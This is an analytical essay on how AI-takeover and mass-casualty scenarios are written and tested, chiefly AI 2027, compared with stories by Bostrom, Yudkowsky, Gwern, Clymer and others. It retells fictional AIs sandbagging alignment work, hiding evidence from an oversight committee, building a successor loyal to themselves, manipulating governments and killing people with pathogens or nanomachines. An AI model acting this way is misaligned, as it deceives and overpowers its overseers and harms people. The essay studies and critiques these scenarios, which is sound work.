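# Mass-casualty scenarios in AI risk writing: how they are built, what they are used to argue, and how their claims can be tested

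## What is a mass-casualty scenario in AI risk writing?

A mass-casualty scenario is a story about the future of artificial intelligence, usually with dates, in which a chain of events kills a large share of humanity. People who worry about AI write such stories to make an abstract danger concrete enough to examine. The best-known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Near its end, an AI system called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in the world's big cities, "lets them silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray". Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

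Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, is a former OpenAI researcher who left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it livelier. They published it at the start of April 2025, and The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described it that week as "a detailed fictional scenario". The plot follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, through 2027, then splits into a "slowdown" ending, in which some humans keep control of the technology, and a "race" ending, in which they lose it. The spray appears in the race ending, in a passage set in mid-2030 that is followed by only one more paragraph.

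### One event in four forms

Scholars who study the future disagree about what a scenario is, and Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reports "considerable self-avowed confusion" among them. In AI risk writing, the word mostly means a concrete account of one way the future could go, told as a sequence of events. A forecast is a claim about the future with a stated probability or range. A threat model is more general and needs no date. It describes who or what could cause a harm, how they could do it, and what they would need. A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test an argument, even if the case could never happen.

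Here is the chemical-spray sentence in each form.

| Form | The same event |
|---|---|
| Scenario | In mid-2030 Consensus-1, which already runs a vast robot economy, releases biological weapons in major cities and kills almost everyone within hours. |
| Forecast | There is a 5% chance that before the end of 2030 an AI system acting against human wishes kills more than half of humanity with biological weapons. |
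| Threat model | An AI system whose goals conflict with human survival could kill most people with biological weapons, provided that it could obtain them unnoticed, that nobody could switch it off and that it no longer needed human labour. |
| Thought experiment | Suppose an AI system could kill everyone at no risk to itself, and cared as little for human wishes as people care for those of insects. Would it have any reason to hold back? |

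(The 5% is an invented figure, there only to show the form. *AI 2027* has no number at this point.)

Different things count against each version. A threat model fails if one of its conditions can never be met. A thought experiment fails if its conclusion does not follow, or follows only because of an unstated assumption in the set-up. A peaceful 2030 would barely count against a 5% forecast, so a fair assessment would need many forecasts by the same people. A scenario is the hardest to judge, because it is almost certainly false as written and its authors know that.

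In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo called the probability of "literally this scenario" extremely small, since every added claim lowers it. Yet *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, states at the top, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". He told Sun that his scenarios differ from ordinary fiction because they try to predict, while fiction writers mostly want to entertain or to win an argument. He expects events to broadly resemble the story. That is a real claim, but it is hard to test because it leaves open how much resemblance is enough.

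The date in the title has caused similar confusion. Readers can take it as a prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) will arrive in 2027, which is a much stronger claim than the authors believed. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 13% and 2029 10%, and spreads the rest over the following decades, then 2027 is the mode even though there is an 85% chance that AGI won't arrive that year, and the median falls after 2029.

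### What has to happen before the spray

Consensus-1 kills people in the story because it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. The misalignment begins several systems earlier. OpenBrain writes a document of goals and rules for its AI systems and trains them to follow it, but the training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow area nobody can tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. By September 2027, a system called Agent-4 has come to value AI research and its own influence, and it treats everything else as a constraint. It then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 later makes a deal with China's leading AI, which has misaligned goals of its own, and together they design Consensus-1. Both governments install it, believing it will keep the peace.

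All this happens quickly because of an intelligence explosion, which is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) places its start at the point where AI systems can design and build more capable successors by themselves. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier is about 3 in January 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September, by which time OpenBrain makes roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. Total progress speeds up by less, because computing power grows at its ordinary pace. The speedup leads in December to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive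 task.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control of their future. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer stop it. In the scenario, this happens about two and a half years before the mass killing, and for most of that time life is pleasant, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. The loss of control and the killing need separate explanations, because someone could accept that humans might lose control of AI and still doubt that mass death would follow.

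The story fills the gap with an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, so production grows rapidly. An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would lose its electricity, so Consensus-1 has to wait until machines can do their work. By the end of 2028 the new factories produce a million robots a month. The authors estimate that such an economy would double in about a year even without human trade, compared with about twenty years for the present economy. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on American industry and reaches a similar figure for a fully automated economy. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) goes further and argues that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days. These are all calculations about economies that do not exist yet. In the story,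 the growth also gives Consensus-1 a motive for killing people, because by 2030 the robots have run out of room and people are in the way.

Biological weapons also appear earlier in *AI 2027*, but there the risk is misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause harm. In July 2027, outside testers find that a cheaper version of one of OpenBrain's systems would be alarmingly good at helping amateurs make biological weapons. The safeguards hold, no attack happens, and by the end of the year the public remembers the warnings as scaremongering.

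Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* makes the same basic division between humans who turn AI into a weapon and humans who lose control of it. So does the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, which lists biological and chemical risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The *AI 2027* ending combines elements of both categories, since it pairs a biological weapon with an AI that nobody directs. The distinction matters for evidence because a test in which a chatbot helps a novice with dangerous biology provides some evidence about misuse, but very little about whether an AI would ever attack on its own.

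### Where the method comes from

Scenario planning is older than the worry about AI, and it began as a way to study mass death. Most accounts trace it to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, according to SRI's *Scenario planning*. Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*, which INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* dates to 1960, works through a series of hypothetical nuclear wars. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes how he added estimates of the dead and accounts of how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

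Nobody had ever fought such a war, so there were no cases to study. *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded, gives this as one reason to invent some, since artificial "case histories" partly make up for the shortage of real ones. Another reason is that a story forces the analyst to deal with details that an abstract argument lets him skip. To critics who found scenarios dangerously far from reality, the text replies that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device". That is a fair reply, but it also means that a scenario can't get credit if its events later happen.

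The oil company Shell tried Kahn's approach in 1971 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973. Pierre Wack, who ran that part of Shell's planning, explains in *Scenarios* (1985) that he had lost faith in forecasts because they work while the world stays the same and fail when it changes, which is when a company needs them. In one of his examples, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters in the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

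Wack's team at Shell first presented top management with four internally consistent futures for the oil market, but the managers could not act on any of them. The team then began to separate what was already settled from what was still open. Wack gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that it has fallen knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. Wack considered scenarios successful if they changed managers' assumptions about how the world works. He claims that Shell was ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

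AI forecasters took up the method around 2021 for a different purpose. In *Vignettes workshop* (June 2021), Kokotajlo invited people to write plausible histories of the future and criticize the implausible parts of each other's, for example by asking why the American government had not stepped in. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists among its aims checking whether abstract views about AI, especially "hypothesized extinction scenarios", have any plausible concrete version. The plan was to revise each story until complaints about its realism died down. This is a decent way to catch blunders, but it measures what like-minded readers find believable, which may not be what will happen.

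Kokotajlo's own contribution, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), was closer to a prediction. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and continued year by year. He complained that most stories "are written backwards" from an ending the author has already chosen. He expected events to diverge from his version quickly, and challenged anyone who criticised him for this to produce an equally detailed history from 2021 that had proved more accurate. *AI 2027* grew out of this method.

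Some AI writing also follows the Shell tradition. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, completed in the same month as *AI 2027*, considers nine developments, including automated AI research and a binding international safety agreement. Each either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, sorted the rest into about ten types, and called the result "not predictive". It named both Shell and Kokotajlo's 2021 story as models. It would be reasonable to criticise *AI 2027* if its scenario did not come true, because its authors invited that criticism, but the *Possible Futures* scenarios were not written to be judged that way.

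### Could it happen, how likely is it, and what should people do?

Arguments about mass-casualty scenarios tend to run these questions together, and a scenario bears on them very unevenly.

A scenario is most useful for showing whether something could happen. One route in which every step is possible is enough to show that the outcome is possible, and writing the route out in full is a good way to find steps that fail. However, a flaw in one route doesn't rule out others, and a claim that something could happen needs a date. Computer Weekly summarises the International AI Safety Report as finding that AI systems are not yet capable of bringing about a loss of control, and that there is too little evidence to determine when or how they might be. Axios also reports the finding about present systems, but points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Neither article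 settles what a superintelligence could do in 2030.

A story by itself tells readers very little about how likely its events are. Insiders give estimates of "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and Axios collects some of them. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, and also that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". They also define doom differently. Some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. A p(doom) of 20% is therefore not a 20% chance that events will end as they do in *AI 2027*, or even a 20% chance of mass death.

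What people should do also depends on what a precaution would cost and whether it would work. *AI 2027* describes its story as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and it does not offer even the slowdown ending as a plan. In the story, a few American officials consider in August 2027 the possibility that an AI might go rogue. They think it unlikely, but they still agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres. A reader who gives the race ending one chance in a thousand could approve of that decision, while a reader who thinks the ending nearly certain could call the system a waste of time, since Agent-4 is running OpenBrain's cybersecurity a month later.

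## How was the ending of AI 2027 written?

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them around mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Lifland gave this history to Daniel Filan in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP*, which came out in August 2026, some months after they recorded it.

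The team wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021. They began with the months up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. According to the foreword to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, they did this "many times" until they had a version they found plausible. That version had the race ending, though they say they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending".

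Writing forwards only partly keeps the ending from dictating the events, because from the second draft onwards the team knew how the previous one had ended. They also had opinions before they started. When Filan asked how they had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably a combination of things, starting with "the median view of our team going in", and that it is hard to change your view. The story therefore shows where the team's beliefs lead when they follow them year by year, but it isn't separate evidence that those beliefs are correct.

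*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts. (AI Futures Project's *About Us* instead lists more than a dozen exercises behind the scenario, over 30 in total, and hundreds of reviewers.) In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the arrival of AGI. They start at the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outdoes its best programmers and China has stolen a copy.

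AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, chose this starting point because it is the last one that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that the games go in many directions. Most reach superintelligence, though it doesn't always do what people intended, and a few games escalate to a third world war. The authors probably learned more from the games about what a president or a chief executive might do under pressure than about what a superintelligence would do, since all the players are human.

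Scott Alexander joined the project as a volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the last. "The fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours", his co-authors wrote. In his announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, he takes no credit for the forecast, so he may have shaped the wording of the ending more than its events.

The slowdown ending came second and went through several versions. Lifland told AXRP that a story with only one ending would have made the authors look surer than they were. They also wanted to find out what success would require. For a while they tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took more than two or three months of caution, but they couldn't find a believable way for rival governments to allow a longer pause. In the published version, people slow down briefly and get lucky. They wrote the race ending because it seemed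 most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humans could stay in control from the same starting point.

### From the committee vote to the spray

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's researchers have some evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to it, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been using part of its intelligence to spoil the work. Probes that work a little like brain scans also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. (If one member had changed sides, the vote would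 have been a tie.)

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs but leaves it misaligned. Agent-4 then stays and designs its successor, although many people expect a misaligned AI to try to escape. According to Lifland, an escaped AI would have few chips to run on and might get caught, while an AI that its company trusts can use the company's computers and soon gets the government's attention.

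Filan asked why Agent-4 succeeds at its first attempt to make an AI share its goals, when people can't do this. Lifland agreed that the task should be somewhat hard for an AI too. However, Agent-4 has the equivalent of 300,000 researchers working at 60 times human speed, and it holds back other research to give itself more time. He guessed that it puts at least a thousand times as much high-quality thought into the problem as people did. Agent-4 also simplifies the task. It can't work out which of its many conflicting drives are its real goals, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later.

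In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. It is better at office politics than any group of humans. It can tell what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. By December, senior politicians and military leaders can consult it too, and almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions for a pause. "Why stop when we are winning?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, and he nods. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always give it.

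Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans production and ordinary regulations do not apply. At first Agent-5 directs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the effort goes into building more factories.

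In 2029 the United States and China agree to end the arms race that their AIs encouraged. Each replaces its AI with Consensus-1 while international monitors watch. The monitoring doesn't help, because Consensus-1 is a compromise between the goals of the two AIs, not those of the two countries. By early 2030, robots have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then kills them. Robots then scan the brains of the dead and store copies for study or revival.

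### Which steps have research behind them?

Alexander thought many readers had missed the research that came with the story. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he lists five supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (how quickly AI improves once it can automate coding), AI goals and security. He thinks they turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". That is fair for only some steps of the race ending.

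| Step | Date in the story | Numbers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee keeps Agent-4 running | October 2027 | A 6–4 vote | None for the result, and the slowdown ending explores the alternative |
| AI reaches superintelligence | December 2027 | Dated milestones, with the number and speed of AI copies | Takeoff forecast, with ranges |
| Agent-5 serves Agent-4 | November 2027 | 300,000 AI researchers at 60 times human speed | Supplement listing possible AI goals |
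| Company and government defer to Agent-5 | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | No estimate of how likely this is | Short argument about ordinary lobbying |
| Robot economy takes off | 2028 to 2029 | A million robots a month, doubling in about a year | Historical comparisons and a small outside literature |
| US and China install Consensus-1 | 2029 | None | Sketch of how each side could check the other |
| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | A dozen weapons, with most people dead within hours | None |

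The takeoff forecast estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then shortens that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need five years and AI makes progress ten times faster, the step takes six months. Over the course of 2027, the AI in the story goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. This pace is roughly the forecast's median guess. The forecast says the change could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

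The research did not always come before the story. According to Lifland, the team made the compute forecast early and copied its numbers into the text, and they listed possible AI goals before choosing some. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but mostly explained reasoning that the draft already contained. (Critics have since found faults in the timelines model, and Lifland accepts some of them.)

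The robot economy is the only step after December 2027 with much quantitative support, which consists mostly of comparisons. AI 2027 notes that a car factory today produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that plants and insects can double in weeks. These comparisons suggest that very fast growth is physically possible, but they do not show how long it would take to design and build factories that need no people.

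Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, uses the example of Willow Run, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, the factory was producing a bomber every hour. The scenario assumes that a superintelligence could manage a comparable transition in one year, one of the few numbers in the later part of the story. To his credit, Alexander wrote that he was "skeptical" of this, though he could object only on the basis of "vague heuristics" and the forecasters had researched the question.

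None of the five supplements is about diplomacy or biological weapons, and the scenario itself also becomes less detailed as it goes on. Most months of 2027 have their own chapter, while 2028, 2029 and 2030 have one chapter each. When Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, a box estimates how many servers they would need to tap and how long the operation would take (under two hours). The killing of almost everyone on Earth is described in three sentences. There are good reasons not to publish details of a weapon, but without them a critic can check much less of the killing than of the theft.

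### Why the authors guessed anyway

Just before the vote, AI 2027 warns readers that the story is now a guess at the strategy of AI systems more capable than the best humans. It compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The writers thought that stopping there, with an abstract claim that "the intelligence of the system would let it find a way to victory", would have lost much of the project's value, because having to choose specific events had taught them a lot about the situation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a "very small set of people" think about superintelligence through concrete stories.

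In the chess comparison, a beginner can be almost certain that she will lose to a grandmaster, even though any particular checkmate she predicts will probably be wrong. Similarly, someone could be almost certain that AI would defeat us and still think the chemical spray is probably the wrong guess about how. But the comparison only works for someone who already believes that AI would be more capable than us and would act against us, and the spray gives a doubter no reason to believe either.

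AI 2027 is more cautious about persuasion. Alexander reports that the team debated whether AI could become more persuasive than any human, and weakly predicted that it could. But the scenario does not claim that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything, partly because such claims "naturally engender skepticism". Agent-5 instead wins people over by ordinary lobbying and by giving good advice. The team says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is a sensible way to build an argument, since a plot that needs less from the AI is harder to dismiss, but a slightly odd way to make a prediction, because what readers will find believable has no bearing on what will happen.

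Lifland also described the difficulty of deciding how many surprises to include. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one in the five years from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%, if the months are independent. But any particular surprise the writer adds will almost certainly be wrong, and critics will point to it. AI 2027 aimed for a compromise, and Lifland thinks it probably included too few surprises.

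They also wanted the story to be short. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that a biological attack would be unlikely to wipe people out as neatly as in the story. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that he too had a gut feeling that reality would be "a lot less... clean", and that the team had been under pressure to keep things simple. He could imagine a messy war instead, but he still thought humanity's prospects would be grim, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

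Some details stayed in the scenario because they were hard to change. Lifland said that moving the arrival of advanced AI to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his modal year and partly, as Alexander admits in *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team considered possible. In the same post he writes that a misaligned AI could move against humans "as early as 2030", so the scenario's date of mid-2030 for the killing is closer to an early date than to a best estimate.

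AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a lead over its American rivals because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the project began in early 2024. The race looked tighter by the time the authors were close to publishing, but they kept the lead because changing it would have had "ripple effects throughout the whole scenario". The lead affects the ending because Agent-4's decision to stay inside OpenBrain looks best when one company has most of the government's trust. Filan pointed out that with three equal companies, only a third of the government might listen to each AI. Lifland thought one company might still win most of the government's trust, but he wasn't sure.

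### How confident are the authors?

They are much less confident about the killing than the story might suggest. Filan asked whether a misaligned AI would kill all humans, and Lifland put the chance below 50%. He recalled that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. His main reason for doubt is that an AI in full control could keep people alive at very little cost, for example by moving them to Antarctica. (These figures are for killing everyone. He did not give one for killing most people.)

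The AI's goals are also a guess. In the story, Agent-4 comes to value knowledge and influence for their own sake, although they are normally useful as means to other goals. Lifland wasn't certain how likely the team had thought this outcome was, but remembered "maybe 10% or 20%". He added that any specific set of goals would be unlikely, because nobody knows how to predict them.

Consensus-1 waits a long time before killing people, and Lifland told AXRP, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing". The general idea is that the AI loses almost nothing by waiting until it is extremely sure that it no longer needs human workers. He conceded that this may be "a bit of a weird combination", since the AI has to be certain that people won't take back control while it is still unsure whether it can manage without them. Filan suggested that the length of the wait depends on how long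 it takes to build factories and robots, and Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic. On this logic, slower industrial growth would delay the killing.

Lifland sounds much surer about the end of 2027, by which point, he said, "you're basically screwed". He called the result "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AI systems that run everything, meaning that it does not depend on any one mechanism. He thinks the AI would probably not kill everyone, so the overdetermined result must be that the AI achieves its goals, whatever that means for people.

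This confidence depends more on politics than on weapons. In the December 2027 chapter, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. They never try, since Agent-5 is extremely useful and they have no proof that anything is wrong. The point of no return therefore depends on a judgement that officials would go on trusting an AI like this, for which AI 2027 offers a plausible argument but no estimate. A reader who thinks Congress or the army would switch Agent-5 off in time is disputing a far more important part of the scenario than the spray.

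The sentence about the spray illustrates one thing an AI might do after it had won. Replacing it with a messy war, or with a reservation in Antarctica, would not require any changes to the story before 2030.

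## How do other scenarios bring about mass death?

Some of the best-known stories in which AI kills everyone are older than *AI 2027* and involve different weapons. In one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI secretly spreads something that copies itself around the world, at concentrations too low to detect. At a set time, tiny factories everywhere start making nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence could probably come up with something more effective.

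Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a shorter version in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). Most of the list is about why it is hard to make AI safe, and the scenario takes up only a few lines near the top. An AI with internet access gets an unwitting person to do laboratory work, which leads to microscopic machines that multiply, hide in people's bodies and "strike on a timer". Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound" model, meaning he expects a real superintelligence to do at least as well.

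In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, published the same year, a routine experiment at a fictional technology company accidentally produces an AI. The AI hacks its way out overnight while the researcher responsible is asleep.

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* appeared in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. In it, an AI called U3 tricks the United States and China into a war and then releases engineered pathogens. Clymer, whom The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* introduces as a safety researcher at Redwood Research, calls the story his "worst nightmare", not a prediction.

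Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, because it knows that people will then turn to it for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only one way things could go.

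| Story | Who acts | Means | Hidden or open | Speed | What the AI has beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | The AI | Self-copying tiny machines | Hidden, then a strike everywhere at once | Sudden, after long preparation | The ability to develop advanced weapons in secret |
| Yudkowsky (2022) | The AI, with an unwitting helper | Self-copying tiny machines | Hidden, then a strike everywhere at once | Everyone could die within the same second | Internet access |
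| Gwern | The AI | Tiny machines | Hidden for days, then open | About a month from start to finish | A billion hijacked devices |
| Clymer | The AI, with human recruits | Engineered pathogens | Secret preparation, open attack | About seven months until 3% of people are left | Its developer's datacentres, copies abroad and secret bases |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | The AI | Engineered virus | In plain sight, because the virus seems mild | Slow, since people must first fall ill and seek cures | A way to make the virus |
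| *AI 2027* | The AI | Biological weapons | Hidden, then triggered | Hours | Both governments' trust and a robot economy |

In all of these stories the AI attacks on its own initiative, and most of the people who help it are deceived. The stories differ most in what the AI has before it attacks, which ranges from an internet connection to most of the world's industry.

Bostrom's book lists six "superpowers" that an AI could use to take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. The scenarios rely on different ones. Yudkowsky's 2022 version, "AGI Ruin", relies mostly on inventing technology, Gwern's on hacking, and *AI 2027* on manipulation and economic growth. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be a brilliant inventor therefore has a good objection to "AGI Ruin" but a much weaker one to *AI 2027*.

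### How the weapon holds the plot together

Bostrom, Yudkowsky (in 2022) and *AI 2027* all describe a weapon that first reaches almost everyone without making them ill, then acts on them all at once, so nobody has any warning to respond to. This deals with an obvious objection to any story about a global plague, which is that people would notice. If people fell ill as the plague spread, the first patients would go to hospital, governments would close borders, and some people would get away.

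In Clymer's scenario, people notice the attack while it is happening. Television reports hundreds of patients in 30 cities, a scientist soon finds that the disease was engineered, and most countries lock down. The United States and China sign an emergency treaty. Clymer therefore has to explain why the response fails. U3 had started a war between the two countries with planted intelligence and a faked order to a naval ship. It had aimed for a nuclear war, but officials were too suspicious. By the time of the treaty, both countries have fired most of their long-range missiles, and when their armies finally strike U3's bases, many turn out to be decoys.

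Clymer's scenario takes far longer to tell than one with a hidden trigger, but it gives a sceptic more to examine. Someone who knows how navies authenticate orders could explain why the faked order would fail, while the trigger in *AI 2027* has no comparable detail to check. Clymer's dates are also inconsistent, because the war begins in July 2026 and the pathogens are released in June, supposedly two weeks later.

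Gwern's scenario relies on speed instead. The AI works out that hiding for years would give it better odds if nobody has noticed its escape, but it can't be sure of that, so it hurries. Three days after it starts stealing money, a government AI at a national laboratory realises what is happening and tells its overseers to shut everything down. They run the government AI again in case this is a false alarm, and hijacked drones destroy it before it can finish. By the time people cut off large parts of the internet, doing so mostly hurts companies that follow the rules.

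A plague would also leave survivors, so *AI 2027* adds drones to kill them. In Clymer's scenario, 3% of people survive, or roughly 240 million. His AI, U3, collects those it can find and keeps them in glass domes, because it still has "a grain of morality" and looking after them takes few of its resources. Lifland gave a similar reason for doubting that AI would kill everyone.

Unlike Consensus-1, U3 kills most people before robots can replace them. Robots do not outnumber its human workers until 2031. A commenter on the story objected that the surviving 3% of people couldn't keep all the necessary industry going, so the AI would soon stop working. Clymer does offer an answer, which may not be sufficient: U3 has hidden chips, batteries and machinery on several continents, and it recruits criminal gangs and cults to work for it in return for protection from the plague.

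U3 takes this risk because other AIs, some of them loyal to humans, are becoming stronger and more numerous, and could catch up if it waited. In *AI 2027* the rival AIs have already made a deal, so Consensus-1 can wait. The number of powerful AIs and whether they cooperate may therefore matter more than the weapon in determining whether the killing comes before or after the robot economy.

These plot devices make a story harder to dismiss, but each adds another thing that the AI has to get right. They also come from people with no special knowledge of weapons. Halfway through his story, Clymer stops to admit that he is 22, hasn't seriously studied biology since high school, and is trying to invent a weapon for "a godlike superintelligence". He had considered just asserting that U3 would find some way to win, but this "superintelligence of the gaps" didn't satisfy him, so he continues with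 a warning that his guesses are "probably wildly off".

### From tiny machines to germs

The weapon in earlier versions by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Gwern was mainly nanotechnology. By 2025, it was biological in all three new stories.

The nanotechnology goes back to Eric Drexler, an American engineer who proposed shrinking factories until they could build things molecule by molecule. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that worked on the idea in the 2000s, describes a nanofactory as a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn simple chemicals into products with every atom in its intended place. If each nanofactory could build another, their number could keep doubling, and after thirty doublings one would have become about a billion.

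Tiny machines are convenient for a storyteller because they can both kill people and replace them. The AI in "AGI Ruin" can do without a robot economy because its machines can build whatever it needs. A virus can't run a power station, so writers who switched to biology had to find the AI's workforce somewhere else. This helps explain the million robots a month in *AI 2027* and the gangs and cults in Clymer's story. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the virus gives people a reason to keep the AI running.

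The most detailed criticism of the nanotechnology version is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist. It traces Yudkowsky's name for his machines, "diamondoid bacteria", to a tweet he wrote in September 2021. No scientific paper seemed to use the name. "Diamondoid" normally refers to a family of small, very stiff carbon molecules, and researchers had studied how to build with such materials. They hoped to place carbon atoms on a diamond surface, then assemble complex structures, then do this in parallel, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

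Efforts to build structures by placing atoms with a tool barely got started. To place a pair of atoms, a tool at this scale has to form a chemical bond with them and then break it, and the atoms may stay bonded to the tool. In one simulation that titotal describes, the better of two designs failed to deposit the atoms four times out of five. A later simulation reported success every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The only team to attempt experiments, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry images of the surface, and switched to silicon.

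titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. In the LessWrong discussion *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal stressed that this was an examination of one proposed weapon and did not refute AI risk as a whole.

Kokotajlo replied under the post that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years, not how fast human research was going. He thought there was an 80% chance that a diamondoid nanofactory was possible in principle, and a 95% chance that one made of some material was. He thought there was about a 50% chance that something like a nanofactory would actually appear, and a 5% chance that a diamondoid one would.

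titotal gave the diamondoid version at most a 10% chance of being possible even in principle. Both agreed that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria was very likely possible, so their main disagreement was about time. titotal expected experiments to set the pace, because someone has to prepare samples, repair equipment and find out why the last attempt failed. An AI working in secret would either have to employ people, who work at human speed, or build an automated laboratory, which would also take people and probably years. Kokotajlo thought that with an obedient country at their disposal, a million superintelligences might build the laboratory in less than a year. titotal doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, or that nobody in the country would tip off the rest of the world.

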